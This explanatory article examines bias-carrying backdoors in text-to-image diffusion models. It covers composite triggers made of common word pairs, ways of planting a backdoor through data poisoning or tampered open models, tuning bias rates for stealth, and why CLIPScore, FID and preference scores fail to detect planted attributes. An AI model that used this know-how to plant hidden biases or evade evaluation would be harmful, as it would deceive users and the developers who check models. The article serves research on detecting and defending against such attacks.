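# Why backdoored image models are hard to detect when the backdoor carries a bias

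## What is a backdoored image model, and how can a backdoor carry a bias?

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. A backdoored model has been tampered with so that it draws ordinary pictures for almost every prompt but changes them in a chosen way when the prompt contains a particular word, character or phrase, called the trigger. Crude backdoors replace the requested picture with one fixed image, while others keep what the user asked for but add a bias. Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, tampered with a model so that prompts containing both "president" and "writing" usually produce a bald president in a red tie. The picture still shows a president writing, so a user who asked for that has little reason to suspect anything.

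OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the output of the company's image tools at 4 billion images a week. At that volume, if a backdoor's pair of trigger words appeared in the prompt for only one image in 100,000, the backdoor would still bias 40,000 images a week.

### From prompt to picture

Most leading text-to-image systems are diffusion models. To train one, engineers mix random noise into pictures, at every strength from a faint grain to pure static, and have a neural network predict the noise. To generate a picture, the software starts from static and repeatedly removes some of the noise that the network predicts, often over a few dozen steps, until a clean picture remains. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, greatly reduced the computation required by working on a compressed version of the image, which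 a decoder expands into pixels at the end. Stable Diffusion, the family of open models that backdoor researchers mostly use, follows this design.

The prompt enters through a text encoder, a language model that converts the words into vectors (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). Early versions of Stable Diffusion used the encoder from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Recent systems often use a full language model instead (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *i1*).

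The design of Rombach and colleagues then connects the words to places in the picture through cross-attention, which computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V. Q holds a vector for each region of the unfinished picture, K and V hold vectors for each word, and d is the length of the vectors being compared. QKᵀ scores every pairing of a region with a word. Softmax turns each region's scores into weights that add up to 1, which determine how much of each word's V flows into that region. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, added up these weights over the whole process and drew a heat map for each word, showing, for example, which part of the picture goes with "hat" in "monkey with hat walking". But a word can also affect the picture outside its own region. When they held the layout of a scene fixed and changed a single adjective, the entire image changed along with the noun.

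Many newer models put words and image patches into one sequence, where everything attends to everything, instead of using separate cross-attention. According to *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026), the attention from image patches to words in these models plays the same role as cross-attention.

A random number generator produces the starting noise, and a number called the seed determines which noise it produces. In an example from *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), a user gets five different pictures of tulips from one prompt by drawing five samples of noise. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the noise strongly influences colours and poses whatever the prompt, and that a lion and a cat generated from the same seed often share a broad layout. One picture is therefore weak evidence of what a model tends to draw, and judging that requires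 pictures from many seeds.

### What the prompt leaves open

The prompt "a president writing a letter" doesn't specify the president's age, hair or tie, the colour of the wall, or the time of day. The model has to fill in these details, and it does so from patterns in its training data. Kasaei and Rohban (2025) give examples in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*: "a doctor" may consistently produce a man in a white coat, "a wedding cake" a tall white tiered one, and "a man and a dog" a man walking the dog on a leash. The model can also add whole objects that the prompt didn't mention, such as oranges in "a bowl of apples".

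To study when such details emerge, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture using only the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. For the prompt "capital letter a", for example, the question was what colour the letter would be (dark green). Between steps 6 and 21, answers about texture, colour, clothing and hair improved a great deal, while answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved relatively little. That fits a process in which composition settles before details, though the experiment measures what a second model can read at each step, and the image model may have fixed a detail before the second model can read it. A bald head and a red tie would be among the late details.

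Bias in an image model shows up in the details it fills in when the prompt doesn't specify them. If the prompt asks for a bald president, an image of one is the correct output and not a sign of bias.

### Natural and planted bias

A single picture of a male doctor is no sign of bias, while 95 in a hundred may well be. Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, accordingly define bias as a difference between two frequencies:

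Bias(c, a) = P(a appears, given c in the prompt) − desired P(a, given c)

Here c is a concept in the prompt, such as "doctor", and a is an attribute that the prompt did not request, such as "male". Anyone can estimate the first term, which Naseh and colleagues call the bias rate, by generating many pictures and counting the share that show the attribute. A positive result means the model produces the attribute more often than it should, and a negative result means it does so less often.

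Cai and colleagues distinguish natural bias from planted bias. A natural bias is a skew that comes from unbalanced training data and that nobody intended. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) describes several points where it can enter. The text encoder may already associate "doctor" with men, and the denoising network then tends to exaggerate whatever was most common in its data. A planted bias is a skew that someone deliberately added and tied to a trigger. The formula measures only the size of a skew, so it can't distinguish between the two.

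The second term, the target share, is difficult to choose. Smith and colleagues cite a model that drew women in about 10% of its pictures of engineers, although the share in its training data was 25%. Someone who wants equal numbers of men and women gets a bias of 0.10 − 0.50, a shortfall of 40 percentage points. Someone who only wants the model to reproduce its training data gets a shortfall of 15 percentage points. Someone who compares the pictures with the actual workforce would get a third number. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, accept that people may reasonably disagree about the target, so their system has the user declare one and then measures the distance from it. *FairGen* (2025) presents a method for steering a model towards a chosen mix, but leaves the definition of a fair mix out of its scope because it may depend on the use.

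Census data can't supply a baseline for a planted attribute such as a red tie. The sensible baseline is probably the same model before anyone tampered with it. In one test by Naseh and colleagues, a bald president in a red tie appeared in 64.6% of pictures from the backdoored model and 12.0% from the clean one, so the backdoor added about 53 percentage points. A baseline of zero would attribute the full 64.6% to the attacker, including pictures the clean model would have produced anyway.

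A bias is planted if somebody chose it and hid it from the people using the model, even if it makes the model's output fairer. One backdoor built by Naseh and colleagues makes doctors dark-skinned when the prompt also contains "reading". Nizam and Davis found that over two-thirds of ordinary pictures of doctors show light skin, so a mild version of that backdoor would bring the model closer to equal shares. Naseh and colleagues also note that the technique could correct biases.

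The formula also doesn't specify how narrow c should be. For example, c can be "president" alone or "president" together with "writing", and the two may give very different results in a backdoored model.

### What a backdoor can change

The idea of a backdoor is older than image generators. Researchers first studied it in classifiers, models that assign an input to one of a limited set of labels, and there the attacker can only make the model choose a wrong label. An image generator offers far more room, as Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences. Their definition has two halves: the backdoored model performs normally on clean inputs, and it produces what the attacker wants when the input contains the trigger. (A few early attacks hid the trigger in the starting noise. For text-to-image models it is usually in the prompt.)

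Lin and colleagues sort backdoors by their target: a fixed image, a patch on the image, an added object, a replaced object or a new style. Several of the examples below come from a list in *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), and the style example comes from *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Dong and colleagues, 2023). The bias backdoor of Naseh and colleagues needs its own row. Researchers built all of these backdoors to study them.

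| What changes | Example | Does the picture still match the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | A nonsense word brings up a picture of a hacker (*Backdoor Sentinel*) | No |
| A patch | The sentence "I like this photo." adds a preset image patch (*Backdoor Sentinel*) | Yes, apart from the patch |
| An object | "Beautiful dog" yields a zebra (*Backdoor Sentinel*) | No |
| The style | The trigger turns the result into a black-and-white photo (Zhai and colleagues) | Mostly: the content stays, the look changes |
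| An unspecified attribute | "President" with "writing" yields a bald man in a red tie (Naseh and colleagues) | Yes |

The last column matters most for detection. A user who asks for a dog and gets a zebra knows that something is wrong. A patch is visible to anyone who looks, and an unrequested black-and-white photo at least seems odd. The bald president in a red tie is harder to notice because he looks plausible and contradicts nothing in the prompt.

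Attributes of this kind can serve many purposes. Naseh and colleagues group theirs under five headings:

- commercial promotion: a boy who is eating wears a Nike T-shirt
- political propaganda: the bald president in the red tie
- misinformation: a Chinese person who is eating is always old
- racial bias: the dark-skinned doctor who is reading
- sentiment: a student who is reading looks sad

The attribute doesn't have to belong to a person. In another of their models, the president who is writing sits in front of a yellow wall. Cai and colleagues later used the same general method to build 17 backdoored models, with attributes as specific as a mohawk, a fedora or a sleeve tattoo. Few people would think of any of these as a bias until they had seen it repeatedly.

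### Who could plant one, and who sets it off

Naseh and colleagues consider four ways a tampered model could reach the public. An insider at a developer could slip altered material into the training data. A company that sells image generation could slant its own model for advertising or propaganda. Someone could publish a tampered model on a platform for open models, relying on the community's trust. Or an outsider could post material on the web and hope that a developer collects it for training.

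The routes differ in whom the attacker deceives. If the attacker is an insider or has planted material on the web, the developer is also a victim and has good reason to look for the problem. If the provider is the attacker, its customers see only prompts and pictures, and nobody inside has an interest in checking. People who download an open model can inspect its internals but rarely its training data, which many leading open models don't disclose, as Zeng and colleagues complain. Planting material on the web looks like the least certain route, since the attacker cannot make anyone collect it. Money is hardly an obstacle on any route. In the USENIX Security version of *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2025), Naseh and colleagues put the cost of an attack at $10–15.

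The attacker also doesn't need to be present when the backdoor is triggered. An intruder exploiting a backdoored face-recognition lock has to show the trigger to the camera, whereas a planted bias appears when the victim types the trigger. The choice of trigger therefore matters. Hardly anyone types a nonsense word by accident, so a backdoor that depends on one would mostly be triggered by people who know about it. Naseh and colleagues chose common words, pairing a noun with a verb or an adjective, because ordinary users will combine them without knowing that they trigger the backdoor.

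A composite trigger is made of two or more ordinary words that must appear together to activate the backdoor. For example, if the trigger words are "president" and "writing", a prompt for a president writing a letter should produce an image with a red tie. Prompts for a president giving a speech or a student writing an essay each contain only one of the words, so they should produce what the clean model would have drawn.

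## Why does the attacker keep the model's ordinary performance intact?

A backdoor works only while people keep using the model. If a tampered model draws worse bicycles than the original, developers will pick another one and its trigger will never matter. For a bias with a composite trigger, keeping the model's performance intact involves three requirements:

- A prompt with no trigger word, such as "a bicycle against a wall", should produce what the clean model would have drawn.
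- A prompt with only one of the trigger words should do the same.
- A prompt with the whole trigger should produce a good picture of what the user asked for, plus the planted attribute.

Naseh and colleagues call this utility preservation. Each requirement guards against a different way of getting caught.

### Benchmarks, accidents and the user's eye

Benchmarks consist mostly of ordinary prompts. PartiPrompts, which Naseh and colleagues used to test their own models, has more than 1,600 of them. An attacker's two trigger words are unlikely to appear together in any of these, so the benchmark measures how the model behaves without the trigger. If that behaviour hasn't changed, the model passes. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) writes the requirement as ΔPerf ≈ 0, where ΔPerf is the difference in performance between the tampered model and one trained on untouched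 data. The attack in that paper has no trigger and makes a model add a logo to ordinary pictures.

Partial triggers matter because people type them far more often than whole ones. The first version of *Injecting Bias in Text-To-Image Models via Composite-Trigger Backdoors* (Naseh et al., 2024) reports how often trigger words appeared in about 7 million prompts from users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. "President" appeared in 6,181 prompts and "writing" in 12,820, but only 2 prompts contained both. A backdoor that responded to "president" alone would respond to about 3,000 times as many prompts, so someone would be much more likely to notice the pattern and work out which word caused it. The gap is even larger for "professor" and "cinematic", another pair from the paper, because "cinematic" appeared in 14% of the prompts.

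*On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with a different attack, which makes harmless prompts produce unsafe images. The effect spread to prompts that the attack didn't target, which made the attack less stealthy.

When the whole trigger is in the prompt, the remaining check is the person looking at the picture. Earlier attacks often failed this check. Jang and colleagues describe one that makes a model draw cats when the user asks for a dog. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) points out that a backdoor is also noticeable when it answers every triggered prompt with the same output, because the model can normally draw almost anything. Naseh and colleagues instead imagine a biased model that still draws a dog when asked for one, but the dog is usually a golden doodle.

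They express the difference with a function φ(x, y), which equals 1 if picture y accurately shows what prompt x describes and 0 if it doesn't. The cat that should have been a dog scores 0, while the golden doodle and the bald president score 1.

### What the attack did to the models

Naseh and colleagues tested six combinations of trigger and bias, three on Stable Diffusion 2 and three on the larger Stable Diffusion XL. For each combination, they had the language model GPT-4 write 300 prompts containing both trigger words, because real ones were too rare to collect. Of these, 100 were short (up to 12 tokens, which are words or pieces of words), 100 were medium (15 to 25) and 100 were long (more than 30). They then generated 6,000 pictures with the tampered model and 6,000 with the clean one, 20 per prompt from different seeds.

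| Trigger words | Planted attribute | Model | Bias rate, clean | Bias rate, tampered | Change in CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | bald, with a red tie | XL | 12.0% | 64.6% | −0.100 |
| Chinese, eating | old | XL | 44.0% | 68.8% | −0.040 |
| professor, cinematic | female | XL | 8.6% | 68.5% | −0.129 |
| doctor, reading | dark-skinned | 2 | 18.2% | 80.8% | −0.012 |
| Einstein, writing | top hat | 2 | 6.9% | 47.4% | −0.045 |
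| president, writing | yellow wall | 2 | 13.5% | 50.2% | +0.1 |

The bias rate rose in every case, by between 25 and 63 percentage points. The rise was smallest for the old Chinese person, whom the clean model already drew 44% of the time. CLIPScore, which measures how closely a picture matches its prompt, hardly changed. For example, it went from 19.8 to 19.7 for the bald president.

On clean prompts, the model scored about 22.1 both before and after the attack. Before the attack, it scored 19.8 on prompts with "president" and "writing", so the gap of more than 2 points comes from the prompts themselves and doesn't show that the trigger damages the pictures. Two models can only be compared fairly on the same prompts.

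Naseh and colleagues report the same clean-prompt score, 22.125, for the untampered versions of Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL. Two different models are unlikely to match to three decimal places, so the researchers may have scored one model and reused the figure. If so, half of the tampered models lack a proper baseline on clean prompts. The comparison on triggered prompts is unaffected, because every row there has its own clean score.

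The attack did worst on partial triggers. One trigger word alone also raised the bias rate, though usually by much less than the two together.

A stable score may also understate the harm to clean prompts, at least for backdoors in the text encoder. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) reports that such backdoors corrupt the meaning of prompts even when no trigger is present. The distortion centres on the concept the attacker targets and spreads to related ones. The usual evaluations concentrate on whether the trigger works and whether the pictures look good, so they can miss this damage. An average over 1,600 assorted prompts could easily hide it.

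### Can the bias rates be trusted?

Naseh and colleagues used LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, to check these pictures rather than having people look at all of them. The model answered a yes-or-no question about each picture, such as "Do you see a top hat?" For the president, it answered two questions, one about baldness and one about the tie. The researchers then compared its answers with people's answers on 500 images.

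For the dark-skinned doctor, people found the attribute in 89.0% of the pictures and LLaVA in 87.4%, and the two agreed on 97.6% of individual pictures. For Einstein's top hat, both found it in 73.4%, but they agreed on only 90.4% of pictures. The totals are identical partly by luck, because the disagreements happened to split evenly. If this comparison covered 500 pictures, LLaVA alone would have reported a hat in 24 and people alone in another 24. People would have found no top hat in 133 pictures, and LLaVA would have wrongly reported one in about 18% of those.

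That error rate can't apply to the clean model too. LLaVA reported a top hat in only 6.9% of the clean model's pictures of Einstein writing, so it must have been wrong in no more than 6.9% of them. The rate is most likely higher for the tampered model because it draws more borderline hats, which people and LLaVA classify differently. The figure of 47.4% is therefore slightly uncertain, but no plausible error would eliminate the 40-point gap. The comparison with people covered only skin tone and top hats, and "Does the person look old?" is probably harder to answer consistently.

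### Strength against stealth

Naseh and colleagues argue that an attacker should raise the bias rate well above the clean model's rate but stop short of making the bias obvious, because users become more likely to notice it as the rate approaches 100%.

Midjourney returns four pictures for each prompt. If each picture has a 64.6% chance of showing a bald president in a red tie, the chance that all four do is 0.646⁴, or about 17%. Most users would see at least one president who looks different, so the set would seem varied. At a bias rate of 94%, the chance rises to 78%, and users would easily notice four nearly identical presidents.

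The figure of about 94% is an average from an experiment by Naseh and colleagues, who generated 1,000 pictures from one fixed prompt for each combination. Between 74.3% and 100% of the pictures showed the planted attribute, depending on the combination. The lower rates in the table come from 300 prompts that vary in length and content. They are probably lower because a long prompt may describe the clothes, lighting and style, which leaves the backdoor less to fill in, and because the two trigger words make up a smaller part of the prompt. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

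The moderate averages reveal less about what a user would notice than Naseh and colleagues suggest, which weakens the argument about stealth. An average of 64.6% over 300 prompts could mean that every prompt produces the bald president about two times in three, or that two-thirds of the prompts produce him almost every time and the rest almost never. Users see only the rate for their own prompt, because they type one prompt and generate again if they dislike the result. The results for fixed prompts show that this rate is close to 100% for some prompts.

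A rare trigger also makes the backdoor harder to detect, but it means the backdoor affects fewer images. Two prompts in the Midjourney collection contained both "president" and "writing", or about one in 3.7 million. At that rate, the trigger would appear in the prompts for about 1,100 of the 4 billion images OpenAI generates each week, and the backdoor would add only about 560 bald presidents in red ties to those the clean model would draw anyway.

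The count of two may be too low, however. Naseh and colleagues report 2,399 prompts with "professor" and none that also contain "cinematic". If 14% of prompts contain "cinematic", about 335 of those 2,399 should contain it by chance. People add "cinematic" to all sorts of requests, so zero is hard to believe, and Naseh and colleagues probably used a stricter rule to count pairs than to count single words. If "president" and "writing" appeared together as often as chance predicts, the backdoor would affect nearly 6,000 images a week. An attacker who wanted a larger audience would have to choose more common words and accept a greater risk of discovery.

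The attacker can also adjust how much each picture changes. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this with mood in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They made pictures gloomier or more cheerful in three ways, and showed 24 people 20 pairs each of an altered picture and its original. For each pair, people chose the picture more likely to contain an implanted bias, or answered "not sure". The second column gives the share of pictures that a vision-language model judged more negative than the original after an attempt to make them gloomier.

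| How the mood was added | Judged more negative | People suspected the altered picture | People suspected the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra adjectives in the prompt | 89.1% | 57.5% | 22.5% |
| The same shift in the encoding of every prompt | 82.2% | 47.5% | 25.0% |
| A shift adjusted to each prompt | 80.2% | 35.8% | 35.7% |

The attacker lost about 9 percentage points of strength by going from the bluntest method to the subtlest. But people could no longer pick out the altered picture, and they suspected the original just as often.

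### Do people notice?

Naseh and colleagues' argument depends largely on the claim that, if a picture matches the prompt, "users tend to overlook other aspects of the image". The 2024 version states this as an assumption. Its human participants checked LLaVA's answers and knew which attribute to look for, so their checks don't show whether ordinary users would overlook it.

The experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closest to a test. Unlike ordinary users, its participants knew that one picture might contain an implanted bias and could see the original next to it. They still did no better than chance against the subtlest method. When asked instead which picture better reflected a particular mood, they chose the altered one 67.3% of the time and the original 8.9% of the time. So they could see the difference but didn't take a serious face or a slumped posture as evidence of tampering.

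This is less clearly true of a bald president in a red tie. The mood in these pictures may appear as a frown in one and a darker background in another, but the tie is the same feature each time. Huang and colleagues call biases with fixed visual features easy to detect and cite the attack by Naseh and colleagues as an example, but they didn't show people any pictures from that attack. Their own biased model also has no trigger, so it alters every picture a targeted user generates, which gives that user many more chances to spot a pattern.

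Jang and colleagues got a similar result with logos. They showed people a mix of 25 altered and 25 original images, warned them that an attacker might have manipulated some, and asked which were fit for training a model. People rarely flagged the logos that blended into the scene, but they easily caught logos pasted on at random. In a second test, people saw a reference picture of the logo before looking at images from the tampered model, and they found the logo in 85% of those images. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second test used only images in which software had already detected the logo. Still, knowing what to look for probably helps a great deal, and the victim of a hidden bias doesn't have that information.

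Research on advertising in chatbots also suggests that people can notice something without suspecting it. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), between 66.67% and 87.50% of participants noticed products or brands in the answers of a chatbot that inserted advertisements, but many had trouble recognising them as advertising. One said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions". The participants were reading text, and a brand name in a sentence may stand out more than a shirt in a picture. But people could well react the same way to a picture of a boy in a Nike T-shirt, noticing the shirt without suspecting anything.

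Two other studies of viewers don't show whether people notice bias unprompted. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (2025), Sim, Brigham and colleagues had 1,881 people use a simulated image generator and controlled how many women and men appeared in its pictures of occupations such as physicist. They measured how strongly participants associated brilliance with men. Stereotypical pictures didn't strengthen the association compared with pictures of neutral objects, while counter-stereotypical ones weakened it. These findings bear on whether a planted bias would influence viewers, but the researchers didn't measure whether participants noticed the skew. The interviewers in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) asked participants directly about stereotypes in the pictures, so the answers can't show what people would have noticed on their own.

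None of these experiments reproduces the situation that matters, in which someone uses a backdoored model for an ordinary task, without any warning, and sees the planted attribute only when a prompt happens to contain the trigger. The existing evidence makes it plausible that most people would not be suspicious of a single biased picture. It is much less clear how someone would react after generating twenty pictures of a president writing a letter and getting a red tie in nearly all of them. Researchers who want the public to see a model's natural bias show many pictures at once. For example, *GLEaN* (2026) blends more than 1,000 images from one prompt into a single face.

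Even a user who spots the pattern may wrongly blame the training data, because the clean model already produces it, though less often. In pictures of Chinese people eating, the clean model made them look old 44% of the time, and the backdoor raised that to about 69%.

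## Why do image-quality scores fail to register a planted bias?

Researchers usually judge image models with an alignment score such as CLIPScore, a realism score (FID), and a preference score that predicts which picture people would choose. None of these scores measures which unrequested attributes appear in the pictures, so all three could miss a planted bias even if every test prompt contained the trigger. When Naseh and colleagues tested their backdoored models, CLIPScore hardly changed, including on prompts that contained the whole trigger.

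### CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed the score to grade captions, and researchers now also use it to grade generated pictures. CLIP has one network for text and one for images, and each turns its input into a vector (512 numbers in the version Hessel and colleagues used). Its developers trained it on 400 million captioned images so that the vectors of a matching text and image point in similar directions. The score is

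CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c is the text's vector, v is the image's vector, and cos(c, v) is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In practice it runs from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. Other researchers use other scales, so the scores of about 20 in the tests by Naseh and colleagues aren't comparable with the scores of about 0.36 below.

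CLIPScore responds to contradictions. When Hessel and colleagues compared correct captions with versions in which one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", the correct caption scored higher 87.2% of the time. But a red tie doesn't contradict "a president writing a letter". The tie changes the image's vector, and the score changes only if the new vector is closer to or further from the text's vector. Two images can therefore match a prompt equally well and still differ a great deal, just as Honolulu and Mecca are almost equally far from the North Pole but very far from each other.

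### FID

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a whole set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, defined it in three steps:

1. Run every picture through Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, and record the activity of a late layer as a list of features.
2. For each set of pictures, calculate the mean of the features and their covariance, which describes how the features vary together.
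3. Calculate the distance between the two sets:

FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C·C_w)^½)

The generated pictures have mean m and covariance C, and the real ones have mean m_w and covariance C_w. Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The first term grows as the means move apart, and the second grows as the covariances become less alike, so a lower FID is better.

The prompts don't appear in this formula, so a red tie has the same effect on FID whether the user requested it or a backdoor added it. A bias in every picture could still move the mean, but that might improve the score. Suppose one feature tracks brightness and averages 5 in the real pictures and 7 in the generated ones. It contributes (7 − 5)² = 4 to the first term. If a bias makes the generated pictures gloomier and lowers their average to 6.8, the contribution falls to 3.24, and the biased model scores as more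 realistic.

Heusel and colleagues checked that FID rises when they visibly damage a set of pictures by adding noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls, or by mixing in pictures of unrelated things. Pictures that are well drawn but wrong are harder to detect with FID. In *PoGDiff* (2025), several models that were supposed to draw particular people mostly drew other people's faces, and FID failed to reflect this because it uses only the mean and covariance of image features.

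### Preference scores

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app in which people typed a prompt, saw two pictures and chose the one they preferred. They used more than 500,000 of these comparisons to retrain a version of CLIP, and called the result PickScore. It multiplies the text and image vectors together and scales the result. For two pictures with scores s₁ and s₂, the predicted probability that a user prefers the first is

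P(first) = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂)

PickScore predicts people's preferences much better than FID does. When Kirstain and colleagues had people compare pictures from nine models, the human ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.917 with PickScore's ranking and −0.900 with FID's.

Unlike CLIPScore, preference scores respond strongly to some attributes that nobody requested. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 40 attributes, one at a time, in 100 pictures of faces, always with the caption "a photo of a face". Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five preference models they tested, including PickScore (0.64). *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that two other preference models, HPS and ImageReward, generally rank pictures of White people highest when the pictures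 differ mainly in race or gender.

A planted bias can raise or lower a preference score, depending on the attribute. An attacker who biased a model toward more attractive faces would probably raise the score. A developer who saw the change would learn only whether the pictures had become more or less appealing, because the score is a single number that doesn't identify the attribute responsible.

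These scores are also poorly suited to finding a bias, because a bias lies in how often an attribute appears across many pictures of the same thing. CLIPScore and PickScore grade one picture at a time, and FID grades a whole set without using the prompts. Researchers who study bias therefore add a separate measure. For example, *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) describes a method for reducing bias and measures its success by how far the mix of genders, ages and races in the pictures is from a target mix. It uses FID and CLIP only to check that the pictures are still good and still match their prompts.

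### A bias that is always on

A backdoor could get a low score simply because the test prompts never triggered it. That explanation doesn't apply to the biased models of Huang and colleagues, which have no trigger and alter every picture. The table shows the results for the subtlest of the three methods in the earlier table, on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| | Unaltered model | Gloomier model | More cheerful model |
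|---|---|---|---|
| Judged more negative | 14.4% | 80.2% | 14.6% |
| Judged more positive | 6.7% | 12.8% | 83.7% |
| Judged the same | 78.9% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CLIPScore | 0.3633 | 0.3637 | 0.3602 |
| FID | 39.297 | 39.135 | 39.499 |
| PickScore | 21.805 | 21.766 | 21.670 |

The biased model, which produces gloomier images, has a slightly better CLIPScore and FID than the unaltered one. Someone choosing between the two on these scores would have no reason to avoid the biased model.

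Huang and colleagues used captions of photographs of people as prompts. For each caption, they generated one picture before adding the bias and one after, using the same seed. They put the two side by side and asked LLaVA 1.6 to describe the differences and then decide whether the right-hand picture was more positive, more negative or similar in mood. They used 1,000 captions for this comparison and for CLIPScore, and 5,000 pictures for FID and PickScore.

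CLIP's image network did respond to the change. The average cosine between the vectors of the original picture and its gloomier version was 0.8793, or an angle of about 28 degrees. The angle between picture and prompt was about 68.7 degrees both before and after. These angles are approximate because they are calculated from average cosines. The image vectors contained the information about the bias, but the comparison with the prompt discarded it.

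FID fell by 0.41%. In *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026), drawing a new set of pictures from an unchanged model typically moved FID by about 0.4%, and the researchers advise treating any gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive. The comparison is rough, because they tested different models and Huang and colleagues reused seeds to reduce random variation, but nobody would take a change this small as a warning.

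PickScore fell by 0.039. If two pictures differed by that much, the formula above would predict that users prefer the original only 51% of the time.

#### How far can the judge be trusted?

The 14.4% figure should be interpreted with some caution. Huang and colleagues describe the baseline as pairs of pictures from the unaltered model, but the reported similarity within pairs is exactly 1, so each pair was almost certainly the same picture twice. LLaVA should have answered "similar" every time, but it reported a difference in mood in 21.1% of pairs. The instruction to look for differences may have caused some of these false reports.

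The problem is worse in Huang and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion XL, where they say the baseline pictures were identical. LLaVA, the judge, rated the right-hand copy more positive 46.9% of the time. They interpret this as a sign that Stable Diffusion XL tends to generate cheerful pictures, but comparing a picture with itself can't show that. The result more likely reflects a tendency in LLaVA's judging.

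These errors can't explain the main result. The same judge rated 80.2% of the altered pictures in one test as more negative and 83.7% of those in the other as more positive, and a fixed preference for one answer or one side would not reverse with the bias. In the human study described earlier, when people picked one picture as better reflecting the mood, they also chose the altered one 88% of the time.

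The 80.2% is the share of pairs in which one picture seemed gloomier than the other, and a slightly weaker smile would count. It isn't a bias rate, so it doesn't mean that 80.2% of the pictures looked sad.

#### Does the result hold elsewhere?

On Stable Diffusion XL, the evidence for pictures of people is weak. LLaVA judged 35.1% of the pictures meant to be gloomier as more negative and 33.4% as more positive, so the quality scores may have stayed stable only because the bias was faint. The results for animals and natural scenes are clearer. The share judged more negative rose from 2.7% to 96.4% for animals and from 1.4% to 92.2% for scenes, while CLIPScore changed by less than 0.001 and FID by less than 1%. On FLUX, a newer model, the share rose from 8.0% to 65.4%, while CLIPScore went from 0.343 to 0.342.

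FID changed noticeably under a blunter method. When Huang and colleagues made pictures more cheerful by adding adjectives to the prompt, LLaVA rated 98.0% of them more positive, and FID rose from 39.297 to 42.343, an increase of almost 8%. PickScore fell by only 0.042, about as little as it did for the subtle gloomy bias. A developer who saw these scores might conclude that the model had become somewhat less realistic, but would have no reason to suspect a bias toward cheerful pictures.

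Most of this evidence concerns mood. A fixed attribute such as a red tie might affect FID more, because it would shift the features in the same direction every time. CLIPScores stayed stable in the tests by Naseh and colleagues, which suggests that alignment scores miss fixed attributes too.

### CLIP similarity as a detector

If a backdoor makes a model draw something other than what the prompt describes, an unusually low CLIP similarity between the picture and the prompt might reveal it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BlackMirror* as a simple baseline for their own detector, flagging pictures with low similarity. They used backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and sets of 200 prompts, half of them with a trigger.

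| What the backdoor changes | Triggered prompts flagged | Clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 100% | 64% |
| One object (four backdoors) | 56–96% | 28–50% |
| A patch | 44% | 50% |
| The style (first backdoor) | 64% | 32% |
| The style (second backdoor) | 32% | 36% |

When the backdoor replaced the whole image, the similarity scores of triggered and clean prompts formed clearly separate groups. The detector still flagged 64% of clean prompts, probably because its cut-off was badly placed, since a cut-off between the groups would flag few of them. When the backdoor changed only an object, a patch or the style, the scores mostly overlapped, so no cut-off could reliably separate them. In the patch test and one of the style tests, the detector did worse than guessing because it flagged clean prompts more often than triggered ones.

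Li and colleagues didn't include a backdoor that adds an attribute the prompt leaves unspecified. Such a backdoor should be even harder to detect, since CLIP similarity missed many replaced objects even though they contradicted the prompt.

### Would a finer score help?

CLIPScore is a crude measure even of alignment. In *DEPICT*, Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) compared many scores with human ratings of how well pictures match their prompts. On the GenAI-Bench benchmark, the correlation with human ratings was 0.168 for CLIPScore, 0.354 for PickScore and 0.720 for the best version of their own metric, DEPICT.

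Much of this improvement comes from asking a vision-language model questions about the picture. TIFA and DSG, two earlier metrics, break the prompt into parts and use questions to check each one. For "a president writing a letter", the questions might be whether there is a president, whether there is a letter, and whether the president is writing. VQAScore instead uses one question about the whole prompt and takes the probability of a "yes" answer as the score. The bald president in a red tie passes either kind of test.

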